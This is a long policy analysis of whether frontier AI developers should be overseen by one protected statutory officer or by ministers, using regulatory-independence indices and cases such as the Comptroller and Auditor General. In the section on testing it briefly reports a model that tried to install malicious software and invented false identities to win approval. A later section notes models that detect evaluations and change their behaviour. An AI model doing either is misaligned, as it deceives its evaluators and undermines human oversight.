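# Independent oversight of AI developers: a single statutory office or duties shared among ministers

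## One protected officer or several ministers: the question

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Overseeing them means finding out what they are doing and whether their systems are as safe as they claim. Governments have taken up this work since 2023 and must now decide who should be responsible for it. One option is to give it to a single officer, under a statute that sets the officer's powers and makes the officer hard to dismiss. Another is to leave it with ministers, often several at once.

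An overseer of AI developers needs to be independent of both the government and the developers. A government may want good news about an industry it is counting on for growth. The developers want their products on sale, and they hold most of the information. Scrutiny is independent when neither can sway what the overseer examines, finds or publishes. Britain has no statute on frontier AI safety. In the autumn of 2026, two parliamentary committees called for a new body: the Joint Committee on Human Rights (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026) and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

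Three public bodies now do most of the official testing and enforcement. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded by the government in 2023, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers but is not a regulator. It has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year, according to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint. Since July 2026 it has been part of the Cabinet Office, the department around the prime minister, which announced the change in *Machinery of Government changes*. The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026 it has enforced the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which include frontier models. It can demand documents, run evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).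 Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when those powers took effect, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small division of the Commerce Department, evaluates unreleased models under voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). The administration has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

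### The tasks of scrutiny

Oversight depends on access to the models, which sit on their developers' computers. Outsiders can test them only if the company agrees or the law obliges it to. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the first American agreements, under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after their public release. AISI relies on similar agreements, which looked fragile in September 2026. News outlets reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete, and AISI wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The following month, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest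 generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He added that a country which relies on other people's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

An overseer with access to a model can check the company's safety claims. Evaluators usually give a model questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Some tests measure dangerous abilities such as hacking. Others look for bad behaviour such as lying, or examine the company's own safety procedures. AISI's researchers remove many of the public version's restrictions before setting a model hard tasks. In one such test, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, Anthropic's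 Mythos reportedly tried to install malicious software and invented false identities to get people to approve its actions, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

The reason for using outsiders is that developers otherwise judge the safety of their own models. According to a summary of the Commons committee's evidence by SCL, a society for technology law, developers told British MPs that they would not release an unsafe model, but each company applies its own safety threshold and decides whether it has met it. Outside testing also has a weakness. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about anything beyond the test's own settings.

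Testing also misses much of what goes wrong during training or inside the company, so an overseer needs incident reports. Britain does not require companies to file them. In the United States, three federal agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and evaluation, and the recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Workers can also be a source. The EU AI Office runs a secure inbox where engineers, contractors and compliance staff can report anonymously on their employers and answer follow-up questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026).

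Publication lets people outside the developer and the government see a review's findings. In the United States in 2026, neither the administration nor the companies had to release the results of a review or disclose that one had taken place, and the White House kept its testing framework confidential, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The remaining task is stopping a release, and of the three bodies only the European one has the legal power to do this. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September 2026 that in extreme cases the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). AISI and CAISI can warn a developer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of statutory access, independent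 verification, mandatory incident reports and a power to restrict or halt deployment.

These tasks depend on one another, which matters for independence. A government that finds scrutiny inconvenient can block it while keeping the overseer formally in place, by letting an access agreement lapse or leaving reports unpublished.

### How many holders, and how well protected

The contrast between an independent officer and a group of ministers conflates two questions: how many people hold the duty, and how well the law protects them from removal.

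A statutory office is a post created by an act of the legislature, which sets its powers and duties. Its holder has protected tenure if they serve a fixed term and can be removed during it only on stated grounds or by a stated procedure. Removal at will means a superior can dismiss the holder without giving a reason. Where several people are responsible for oversight, they may form a commission, whose members make decisions together, or they may have shared duties, where several ministers or bodies divide the task or hold it jointly.

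| | One holder | Several holders |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected tenure** | The Comptroller and Auditor General, head of public audit in the UK: a single ten-year term, with removal only at the request of both Houses of Parliament | The UK's Electoral Commission, which oversees elections and party finance: removal of a commissioner only at the request of the House of Commons, on stated grounds |
| **Removal at will** | The British technology secretary, whose department housed AISI until July 2026 | The British ministers who have divided AI policy between two departments since July 2026 |

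The Comptroller and Auditor General is the best model for advocates of a single officer. The Comptroller is an officer of Parliament who reports to it and whom the government cannot appoint or remove without Parliament's consent. The Comptroller's reports regularly embarrass government departments. The parallel is imperfect because the Comptroller audits the government, while an AI overseer would inspect private companies that the government may be trying to attract.

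Liz Kendall is an example of the single minister. She was technology secretary when Reuters reported in *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) that AISI sat under her department. A prime minister can dismiss a minister without explanation, and in July a new prime minister abolished her department. His AI minister holds a post in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which also split the governance of a £500 million AI investment fund, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*.

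Comparing a protected officer with several ministers varies both the protection and the number of office-holders. If the officer turns out to be freer, the reason might be the protection, in which case a protected commission would do as well, or having one person in charge, in which case a single minister would share the advantage. Separating the two effects requires varying one while holding the other constant. An advocate of the single officer therefore has to show that it would work better than a protected commission such as the Electoral Commission, as well as making the easier case against a few ministers with overlapping briefs.

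### Advising, inspecting and deciding

How much independence an overseer should have depends on what it does with its findings. An adviser supplies evidence and leaves the decision to someone else. British ministers gave AISI this role when they renamed it in February 2025. It was to build a body of scientific evidence to help policymakers, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read parts of a letter from AISI to a committee of MPs. In the letter, which did not oblige him to act, AISI concluded that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it called this conclusion highly uncertain, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

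An inspector has a right to obtain facts, including those the company would rather withhold. The AI Office began to inspect in late August 2026, when it sent model providers its first formal requests for information, which covered model security and independent external evaluation, among other matters. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate a model itself, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

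Deciding means changing what a developer may do. It includes forbidding a release, ordering a recall, and setting the level of risk above which a model must stay off the market.

Independence is easier to justify for advice and inspection than for decisions about which risks to accept. Whether a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon is a question of fact, and an election does not change the answer. If the inspector gets it wrong, the minister can publicly reject the finding and give reasons. But when a decision exposes the public to some chance of that harm for the sake of better medicines, the people who bear the risk have a claim to be able to vote out whoever accepted it for them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee agrees that decisions about the risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. Similarly, British audit law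 allows the Comptroller to report on how economically and effectively a department has spent its money, but not to question the merits of its policy objectives.

The line is blurred, because an inspector chooses what to test and which results to call serious. If Mallen is right about how poorly test results carry over to other settings, every finding contains a judgement about how far to trust it. A published finding can also have the effect of a ban if it scares customers away. Enforcing a limit that somebody else has set is a middle position. According to SCL's summary, the Commons committee wants ministers to set the limits, AISI to supply the technical evidence and a separate regulator to enforce the requirements. Judges are in a similar position to that regulator, since they have strong protection from ministers but apply rules that the legislature wrote. An enforcer who applies a limit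 in a statute has a better claim to protection than one who sets the limit.

### The argument for the protected officer

The case for giving the work to one protected officer can be put in four lines.

1. Scrutiny of frontier developers will at times produce findings that the government does not want.
2. Office-holders whom the government can remove or defund hold such findings back, and protected tenure prevents this.
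3. When several holders divide a duty, nobody answers for failing to perform it.
4. So one protected officer scrutinises more independently than several ministers.

Some findings will almost certainly be unwelcome. CBS News reported that President Trump called off the first signing of an executive order on model testing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. An official finding that a leading American model is unsafe would conflict with that policy.

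The claim about removal concerns how people behave under threat, and it needs evidence. CAISI is the closest current example. Its director lost the job within days of getting it in April 2026, the successor resigned after a few months, and the center stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two unnamed former officials said that someone had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. All this fits the claim but doesn't prove it. The Associated Press identified no finding that provoked the dismissal, and a tiny division without a permanent head might stop publishing for more ordinary reasons. AISI's letter to Burnham doesn't disprove the claim either. AISI sent a bleak warning even though no statute protects it, but the warning helped the prime minister, who was making the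 case for new rules that day.

The claim also has an internal gap, because it mentions money but tenure protects only the officer, not the office's budget. An officer with eight years left to serve but no budget for computing or staff will not discover much that a government needs to suppress.

The claim about divided duties concerns answerability. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to the legislature for what the department does, so MPs know whom to summon when one department holds the task. When two departments hold it, each minister can blame the other. This matters for independence because scrutiny can't be independent if nobody carries it out. But the claim is in tension with the one about removal, since together they require somebody who answers for neglect and is also very hard to dismiss. A statute can ease the tension by listing neglect of duty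 among the grounds for removal, though much then depends on who judges the neglect.

Even if every premise is granted, the dangers of removal and divided duties are reasons to prefer a protected officer to several ministers, but not to a protected commission. The danger of removal is a reason to protect the overseer, whether that is one person or nine. Divided duties can be avoided by placing responsibility in one identifiable place, which a commission that votes and publishes its decision may also provide.

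The four lines also leave out two premises that the conclusion needs. The first is that the developers will not capture the officer, meaning that the officer will not drift towards serving the firms it regulates. Protection from the government does not prevent capture and could make it worse, since a captured officer with protected tenure stays in place until the term ends. The conditions for capture are present, because AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, which NPR calls a lopsided power dynamic. The second premise is that the officer can inspect a developer without its permission. As long as access is voluntary, even an officer whom no minister can dismiss lacks that power.

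The other missing premise is that the loss of democratic control is acceptable. A minister who misjudges a risk must answer to the legislature and eventually to voters. Protected tenure deliberately shields the officer from much of that accountability. The loss is modest for an adviser or an inspector, because an elected minister still decides how to respond to the findings. It is much larger for an officer who can recall a product that millions of people use, even when experts dispute the evidence. A legislature could accept the argument for an inspector and still, without contradiction, leave the power to halt a release with a minister.

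## What independence means and how it is measured

The argument for a protected officer depends on which overseer would be more independent, so assessing it requires a way to compare degrees of independence. Economists and political scientists have worked on measures since the 1980s, first for central banks and later for the agencies that regulate electricity, telephones, banks and medicines. These measures are crude, but to build them researchers had to settle questions that people who call a body "independent" usually leave open.

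### Independent of whom, and in what

A body's independence depends on three things: whom it is independent of, which decisions it makes without them, and what stops them from interfering. AISI's researchers decide how serious a test result is, and Anthropic cannot overrule them because it does not employ them. But they rely on Anthropic to provide the model. The British government does employ them and pays for their computers, so what restrains ministers must be weaker than law, such as habit or the embarrassment of intervening openly.

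Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, define political independence as the degree to which an agency takes its day-to-day decisions without threats or inducements from politicians and without regard to what politicians would prefer. Under the last condition, a regulator who softens a report because the minister would dislike it is not independent, even if the minister never hears of the report. Hanretty and Koop deliberately leave industry out of their definition. Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, include it because regulated firms also have the motive and the means to shape what an agency does. They add that an independent agency must both form its own view and be able to act on it. An AI overseer that worked only from developers' own safety reports would fall short of the first requirement.

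Which decisions a body can make independently matters as much as whom it is independent from. Even the "complete independence" that EU law requires of data-protection authorities applies to the performance of their tasks. An AI inspector could be free to choose its tests while a minister decided whether to publish the results.

Independence does not make an overseer impartial or competent. An officer with ten years of guaranteed employment can still weigh evidence unfairly, out of dislike or admiration for the industry. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that oversight assumes an overseer who can evaluate what they oversee, and that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour during it. A panel of judges appointed for life would be legally free of OpenAI's influence, but without a computer scientist among them they would have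 to rely on the company's own account of nearly everything.

An office can be accountable and still independent, although people often treat the two as opposites. Rost, following the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens, divides accountability into three conditions: others can observe what an office-holder does, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. An AI officer can publish reports and answer MPs' questions without giving anybody a say over the findings. The power to impose consequences can threaten independence, but a statute can allow removal for neglect without allowing it for an unwelcome finding.

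### Central banks and their governors

Economists wanted to measure central bank independence because they suspected that it lowered inflation. Governments are tempted to have the central bank create money to cover their deficits, and a bank that can refuse should keep prices steadier. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) tested this on up to 72 countries, 21 industrial and 51 developing, over the four decades from 1950.

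Cukierman and colleagues read central banks' charters and scored 16 legal features from 0, the least independent, to 1. A governor with a term of more than eight years scores 1, one with a five-year term 0.5, and one with a term of less than four years 0. A governor whom the executive can dismiss unconditionally scores 0, and one removable only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83. The four items on the governor make up 20 per cent of the total. Control over monetary policy counts for 15 per cent and the bank's legal objectives for another 15. Limits on lending to the government make up the remaining half, so the index in effect gives the most weight to the decision that politicians most wanted to influence. A comparable index for AI oversight might give the most weight to the release of unwelcome test results.

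They did not rely on the charters alone, because no law covers every contingency, and custom or political power fills the gaps. Even where the law is explicit, practice may depart from it. So they also counted how often each bank changed its governor. A bank that has had five governors in twenty years has a turnover of 0.25 a year, and fast turnover suggests that governors who displease the government lose the job. For 23 countries, they also surveyed specialists on monetary policy to identify differences between charter and practice.

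In industrial countries, more legal independence was associated with lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence had no such relation to inflation, but inflation was higher where central bank governors were replaced more often. Cukierman and colleagues take this as a sign that law and practice differ more in developing countries.

The method only partly transfers to AI oversight. The economists could check their scores against inflation, but AI oversight has no comparable measure. A country with few reported incidents might have safe developers or an overseer that fails to detect incidents.

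Legal protection is worth having because it makes interference with an agency slower and more visible, but it does not make interference impossible. A governing majority can change an agency's status at any time by passing a law, which is especially easy in parliamentary systems (Ennser-Jedenastik 2016, *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*).

### Gilardi's index

Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, adapted the legal part of this method to regulators. His index has 21 items in five groups and measures formal independence, which is the independence the legal text gives a body. Actual independence is how far the body decides in practice without yielding to government or industry.

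| Group | Items | Matters covered |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | 6 | length of term, who appoints, dismissal, other government posts, renewal, whether the law requires an independent person |
| Management board | 6 | the same matters for the board's members |
| Government and parliament | 4 | whether the law declares the agency independent, its duties to the government, its duties to parliament, who can overturn its decisions |
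| Finances and organisation | 4 | source of the budget, control of the budget, internal organisation, staffing |
| Powers | 1 | whether the agency regulates alone, shares the task or only advises |

Each item again runs from 0 to 1. For dismissal of the head, Gilardi gives 1.00 if it is impossible, 0.67 if the law allows it only for reasons unrelated to policy, 0.33 if the law has no provision, and 0.00 if it is at the appointer's discretion. He then averages twice, first the items within each group and then the five group scores:

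index = (head + board + relations + finances + powers) ÷ 5

Gilardi scored 33 regulators in seven European countries for independence. Among the British ones, the telecoms regulator Oftel scored 0.74, the energy regulator Ofgem 0.64, the Financial Services Authority 0.56 and the Food Standards Agency 0.41. Where a government department regulated directly, the score was 0.00. Regulators of markets such as energy, telecoms and finance generally scored higher than those responsible for food and medicines. Gilardi argues that governments give up control when they need investors to believe their promises. Few companies would build a rival telephone network if ministers might later favour the old state monopoly. An overseer of AI safety would resemble the food regulators more than Oftel, and governments have felt less pressure to make food regulators independent.

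The two-step average gives items oddly unequal weights. Each item about the agency's head counts for one thirtieth of the total, because it is one of six items in one of five groups. The item on powers counts for one fifth, because it is the only one in its group. An agency therefore gains 0.03 if its head becomes impossible to dismiss rather than dismissible at will, but 0.20 if it regulates alone rather than only advising. Gilardi calls any way of combining the groups "unavoidably arbitrary" and weights them equally for simplicity. His statistical results barely changed when he tried different weights, but the choice of weights could still change how two particular designs compare.

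Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the formal independence of regulatory agencies*, criticised the choice of items. Using data on 175 agencies around the world, they treated formal independence as a hidden trait reflected in many legal provisions, much as a pupil's ability is reflected in many exam answers. On this approach, an item belongs in the measure if it tends to go with the others. The method of appointing the head and the scope of the agency's powers did not fit this pattern, so their later study left out both, along with the items on appointing the board and on reporting to the legislature. Gilardi had given an agency full marks on that last item if it owed parliament no report, which comes close to treating independence as the absence of accountability.

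Their method also produces weights of 1.16 for whether the head serves a fixed term, 0.58 for the rules on dismissal, and only 0.13 for the source of funding. The low weight for funding means that knowing who funds an agency reveals little about the rest of its statute, not that money is unimportant.

### An illustration: AISI and an invented officer

This unofficial example scores two British overseers on eight of Gilardi's items to show how the scoring works. The first is an invented AI officer, who is the single head of an office and serves a ten-year term, like the Comptroller and Auditor General. The officer inspects developers, while ministers keep the power to halt a release. The second is AISI, and its scores assume that its head is an ordinary official whom the department can move at its discretion. The example leaves out the board, so the final average covers four groups of items.

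| Item | AISI | Invented AI officer |
|---|---|---|
| Term of the head | not fixed: 0.00 | ten years: 1.00 |
| Appointment | one minister: 0.00 | prime minister and House of Commons: 0.75 |
| Dismissal | at discretion: 0.00 | only for reasons unrelated to policy: 0.67 |
| *Head, average of three* | *0.000* | *0.807* |
| Independence stated in law | no: 0.00 | yes: 1.00 |
| Duties to the government | fully accountable: 0.00 | annual report for information: 0.67 |
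| *Relations, average of two* | *0.000* | *0.835* |
| Source of the budget | government: 0.00 | government: 0.00 |
| Control of the budget | government: 0.00 | government: 0.00 |
| *Finances, average of two* | *0.000* | *0.000* |
| *Powers, one item* | *advice only: 0.000* | *shared with the government: 0.250* |
| **Average of the four groups** | **0.00** | **0.47** |

The officer's total is (0.807 + 0.835 + 0.000 + 0.250) ÷ 4, or about 0.47. The gap between the two totals is not decisive, because the officer's total depends more on the officer's powers than on protection from dismissal. If the prime minister could dismiss the officer at will, the dismissal item would fall to zero, but the total would fall only to 0.42. If this unprotected officer also became the sole regulator of frontier AI, the total would rise to 0.60, well above that of the officer with protected tenure. Under this scoring,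 added power makes up for the lack of protection that the case for a protected officer is meant to address. Hanretty and Koop therefore have good reason to treat the scope of an agency's powers as a separate matter.

Gilardi scores a regulator as more independent if its money comes from outside the government, and for many regulators that money comes from fees on the firms they regulate. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google paid for the officer's work and ministers still controlled the budget, the officer's total score would rise from 0.47 to 0.60. That makes sense for an index of independence from politicians. But an overseer of AI developers also has to withstand pressure from them, and this funding could make it less independent of them, depending on whether the firms must pay by law or may stop when they dislike a finding.

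The largest omission from the 21 items is a legal right to obtain models, which might do more for the officer's independence than anything in the table. Neither column would change if every developer refused to hand over its next model. The items also omit a right to publish. AISI's score of zero accurately reflects its legal protection but very little of its work. It scores the same as a ministry that regulates by itself, although it has technical staff able to test a frontier model and has given the prime minister a bleak assessment in writing.

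### Whether the law predicts the practice

Legal protection is worth arguing over only if it changes behaviour. Two studies of European regulators come to different answers.

Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 agencies in Western Europe. He judged their actual independence by signs such as how often people moved between the agency and politics or industry, how often the two sides were in contact, how partisan appointments were, and how much outsiders influenced the agency's budget and decisions. He used fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each case a degree of membership in a category, here "independent in practice", instead of a plain yes or no. Researchers use it to look for conditions that are necessary, so that the outcome never occurs without them, or sufficient, so that the outcome always follows. Maggetti found that formal independence was neither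 necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice.

A graph in Gilardi and Maggetti's chapter compares 16 agencies' formal and actual independence from politicians alone. Germany's financial regulator and Sweden's competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper, while Sweden's financial regulator and the Dutch telecoms agency had strong statutory independence but little in practice. On the line of best fit, actual independence rises by 0.37 points for each point of formal independence, with a standard error of 0.43, and formal independence accounts for 5 per cent of the variation in actual independence. With so few cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.55 to 1.29, which is compatible with either no effect or a strong one.

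Hanretty and Koop studied a large sample in less depth. They collected the tenures of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in 17 countries and used two proxies for actual independence, both taken from research on central banks. The first is turnover, calculated as one divided by the average tenure in years. The second is political vulnerability, the share of changes of government that were followed within six months by a change of chief executive. They put both on a common scale, averaged them and reversed the sign, so that a higher score means more independence. Then they estimated how this score varied with formal independence, the rule of law and the number of veto players, meaning the parties or institutions that have to agree before policy can change.

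Formal independence modestly predicted actual independence. An increase of one standard deviation (the typical spread between agencies) in formal independence went with a rise of about 0.2 in actual independence, which had a standard deviation of 0.82. A one-standard-deviation increase in the rule of law, about the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. The result for formal independence is also somewhat fragile. When Hanretty and Koop counted departures within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six, it just missed even the lenient 10 per cent level of statistical significance.

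Before any adjustment for country, formal and actual independence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. Gilardi's earlier work suggests part of the reason. He found that governments facing few veto players wrote more independence into their statutes. Hanretty and Koop found that agencies in such countries have less independence in practice, presumably because fewer people can block a politician who wants to punish a regulator. If both findings are right, legal protections tend to be strongest where politicians can most easily get round them, and a simple comparison across countries will hide any benefit the protections bring.

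The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to, because a statute can help on average without being necessary or sufficient in any given case. They also measured different things. Maggetti looked at contacts, careers and budgets, and considered independence from regulated firms as well as politicians, whereas Hanretty and Koop looked only at chief executives' departures and independence from politicians. Hanretty and Koop suggest that such disagreements may also arise because their figures average over an agency's whole life, during which its independence may rise and fall. Their study provides better evidence that statutes matter at all, since it covers more agencies and allows for differences between countries.

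This is still indirect evidence that removable office-holders hold back unwelcome findings, because neither study observed a suppressed finding. A chief executive may last twelve years by standing firm or by never giving offence, and turnover is the same in both cases. Hanretty and Koop checked the biographies of the 26 who had served that long and found no sign of subservience, though biographies are a rough guide. A long legal term also lengthens tenure almost by definition. They reply that many chief executives left before their terms ended and that only a few items in the legal score concern appointment or dismissal. That is a fair reply, but their result still only shows who keeps the job.

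Politicians can also respond to a protective statute by appointing an ally. Ennser-Jedenastik examined about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries between 1996 and 2013. The more formal independence an agency had, the more likely its appointees were to have ties to a governing party. A minister who will be unable to give orders has good reason to appoint someone who will act as the minister wants without them. A ten-year term shields the holder from later governments, but it also makes the initial appointment far more valuable to whoever controls it.

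### Who can fire the supervisor, and who pays

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) offers something much simpler than an index. It calls for a supervisor inside each frontier laboratory, with an employee's access, independent funding and the authority to halt certain actions, such as starting a training run above a stated size. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised the month before to admit outside evaluators. The paper objects that an evaluator working on site can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

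Such an arrangement could weaken over time. Exceptions in the access agreement might grow to cover the parts that matter, or the laboratory might choose the team and end its contract when it became troublesome. The paper proposes one test for all of these: "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". It cites as a warning Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions from the energy company Enron while signing off its books. As a remedy, it proposes a common fund that every laboratory pays into and an independent body administers, so that no laboratory pays the people who examine it.

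The test concerns independence from the developer, but it applies equally well to independence from a government. For AISI, the answer to both questions is the government, so its staff are well placed to contradict Anthropic but not a minister. For an evaluator working inside a laboratory under an ordinary contract, the answer to both is the laboratory. The hypothetical officer would be protected from dismissal but vulnerable to financial pressure.

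The question about pay leaves out the office's budget, which a secure salary does not protect. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite NASA, where a team with separate technical judgement, managers and budget checks the most safety-critical software. As an example of what can happen without a protected budget, Hanretty and Koop describe Steen Gade, who resigned as head of Denmark's environment agency two years after the arrival of a government that he believed wanted to deprive environmental work of funds.

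A supervisor can pass the test of independence and still fail at its job by being less firm than it could be. Britain's Financial Services Authority was independent in law and in practice, according to Gilardi and Maggetti, and had more than 2,500 staff, but it drew public blame for light-touch supervision before the 2008 financial crisis. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

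"Fire" also needs a broad reading. Hanretty and Koop found few outright dismissals, since most chief executives in trouble resigned first. By far the largest group of political departures were people the government declined to reappoint when their terms ran out. One was Abel Mateus, chairman of Portugal's competition authority, who had quarrelled with ministers over his measures against former state-owned utilities. Because his term had run out, a rule against dismissal would not have kept him in office.

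## Protected tenure: appointment, term, removal and budget

A government that dislikes an officer's findings can dismiss the officer, but it can also let the appointment lapse, cut the budget, move the staff elsewhere or hold up the report. The case for a protected officer rests on the premise that protected tenure frees the holder to publish such findings, but a fixed term with limits on removal deals with only some of these threats. Those limits can also fail to prevent removal, as when Hungary's data protection commissioner and 17 American inspectors general lost their posts despite some legal protection.

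### What each protection guards against

Ministers who control the appointment can make every later protection pointless by choosing an ally, because a rule against dismissal will protect the ally too. Ennser-Jedenastik found that party ties were most common among appointees to the most independent agencies. Giving someone outside the government a veto over the appointment reduces this risk, especially if that person benefits from findings that embarrass the government, as an opposition MP does.

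A long term makes it harder for a government to wait for a critical officer to leave. If the officer's term ends soon, a minister can sit out one bad report and then choose a more agreeable successor, but the minister may well leave before an officer who has eight years left.

An officer who hopes for a second term has an incentive to please whoever grants it, and that incentive gets stronger as the first term runs out. A bar on reappointment removes the incentive, but the country also loses officers who have done the job well.

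A statute can limit the grounds for removing an officer or the procedure for doing so. A list of permitted grounds, such as serious misconduct or long illness, prevents a minister from dismissing an officer over a finding, but only if a court can check whether the stated ground is true. A required procedure, such as a vote in both chambers of a legislature, does not depend on a court, but it fails when the government controls every vote required.

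A guaranteed salary stops the government from punishing officers through their pay. The office's budget, which pays for computing power and staff, needs separate protection.

An officer who borrows staff from a ministry depends on that ministry, however secure the officer's own job is. Borrowed staff who expect their next promotion to come from the ministry may be reluctant to upset it. In a case against Austria, the EU's Court of Justice took seriously a related concern, that the country's data protection authority could appear partial because it was formally part of the civil service (Peers, 2014).

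An officer who has all the other protections but no right to publish may produce only a confidential memo to ministers. Developers can also delay a report by claiming it contains trade secrets. The statute therefore has to specify who decides what to leave out, and neither the minister nor the developer is a good choice.

### The Comptroller and Auditor General

The head of British public audit has nearly all of these protections, most of them under the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011*.

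| Protection | Arrangement for the Comptroller |
|---|---|
| Appointment | The monarch appoints at the formal request, or address, of the House of Commons. The prime minister proposes the address and needs the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee. |
| Term | Ten years |
| Reappointment | Not possible |
| Removal | The monarch can remove the Comptroller on an address of both Houses. The Act lists no grounds. |
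| Salary | The prime minister and the committee's chair agree it before the appointment. No part of it depends on performance. |
| Budget | The Public Accounts Commission, a body of MPs, examines the office's request for money. |
| Staff | The Comptroller is chief executive of the National Audit Office, a separate corporation. |
| Publication | The Comptroller reports to the House of Commons. |

The prime minister needs the consent of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee to both the appointment and the pay. The chair is an opposition MP, and the committee examines how departments spend public money. The two may agree on a formula for later increases, which would prevent a government from punishing the officeholder with a pay freeze. The salary is a standing charge on the Consolidated Fund, the government's main account, so MPs do not vote on it each year.

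A Parliament lasts at most five years, so a ten-year term nearly always spans two general elections. A Comptroller can therefore expect to outlast the government that appointed them, or at least to see it stand for re-election.

The lack of stated grounds for removal is surprising in such a well-protected office. In principle, both Houses could remove a Comptroller because they disliked a report. The main protection is that removal requires a vote in the House of Lords, where governments normally have no majority. A determined majority in the Commons might find it easier to abolish the office than to remove the Comptroller, because the Lords can block an address for good but, under the Parliament Acts, can only delay most bills by about a year.

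The Comptroller has "complete discretion" over whether and how to examine the way a department spends its money. The Public Accounts Committee can make proposals, which the Comptroller must consider but need not follow. The office's own spending is more closely supervised. The National Audit Office has a board of nine, including the Comptroller, and the Public Accounts Commission appoints non-executive members and the external auditor, according to the National Audit Office's *Governance of the NAO*. Outsiders can therefore question how the office manages its money but have no say over its findings. An AI officer with a large computing bill would need a similar arrangement.

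The Act also bars a former Comptroller, for two years, from taking a Crown appointment, working for a body that the Comptroller audits, or selling services to the Crown or such a body. This removes a reason to be lenient with a department that might later offer the Comptroller a job. If Parliament copied the rule unchanged for an AI officer, the officer could join OpenAI the day after leaving office, so the equivalent rule would have to name the developers.

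The Comptroller's critical reports are consistent with the premise that tenure frees an officer to publish, but they do not show how much tenure contributes, because the Comptroller also has a legal right to see departments' records and a committee of MPs questions officials about the results.

### Hungary: replacing the office

In 2008 András Jóri became Hungary's data protection commissioner for a six-year term. The law allowed his early removal only on narrow grounds, such as long incapacity, a criminal conviction, a conflict of interest or a failure to declare his assets, according to SCL's *Data Protection Independence for Supervisors*. The government did not have to prove any of these, because the legislature abolished his office. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary violates EU law on ending data protection ombudsman's contract* reported that the abolition took effect on 1 January 2012 and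 that the country's president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead a new authority the legislature had created.

The government knew this was legally risky because a Hungarian research institute had warned it that the European Commission would take action, according to *The Hungarian data protection authority was conceived in sin*, a statement by the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and two other organisations. The Commission sued in June 2012. On 8 April 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by not letting the commissioner serve the full term (*Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary*).

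The Court reasoned that if a state can cut a term short in breach of its own safeguards, the supervisor faces that threat from the first day. This may lead to what the judges called "prior compliance", which, as Peers explains, means obeying the government before it asks for anything. The Court had to find only that the threat could have this effect, not that Jóri had softened a decision. That is a sound basis for a legal rule, since a supervisor who gives in early leaves no evidence of having done so. It is weaker as evidence about behaviour, because it describes what a supervisor has reason to do without showing that any supervisor did it.

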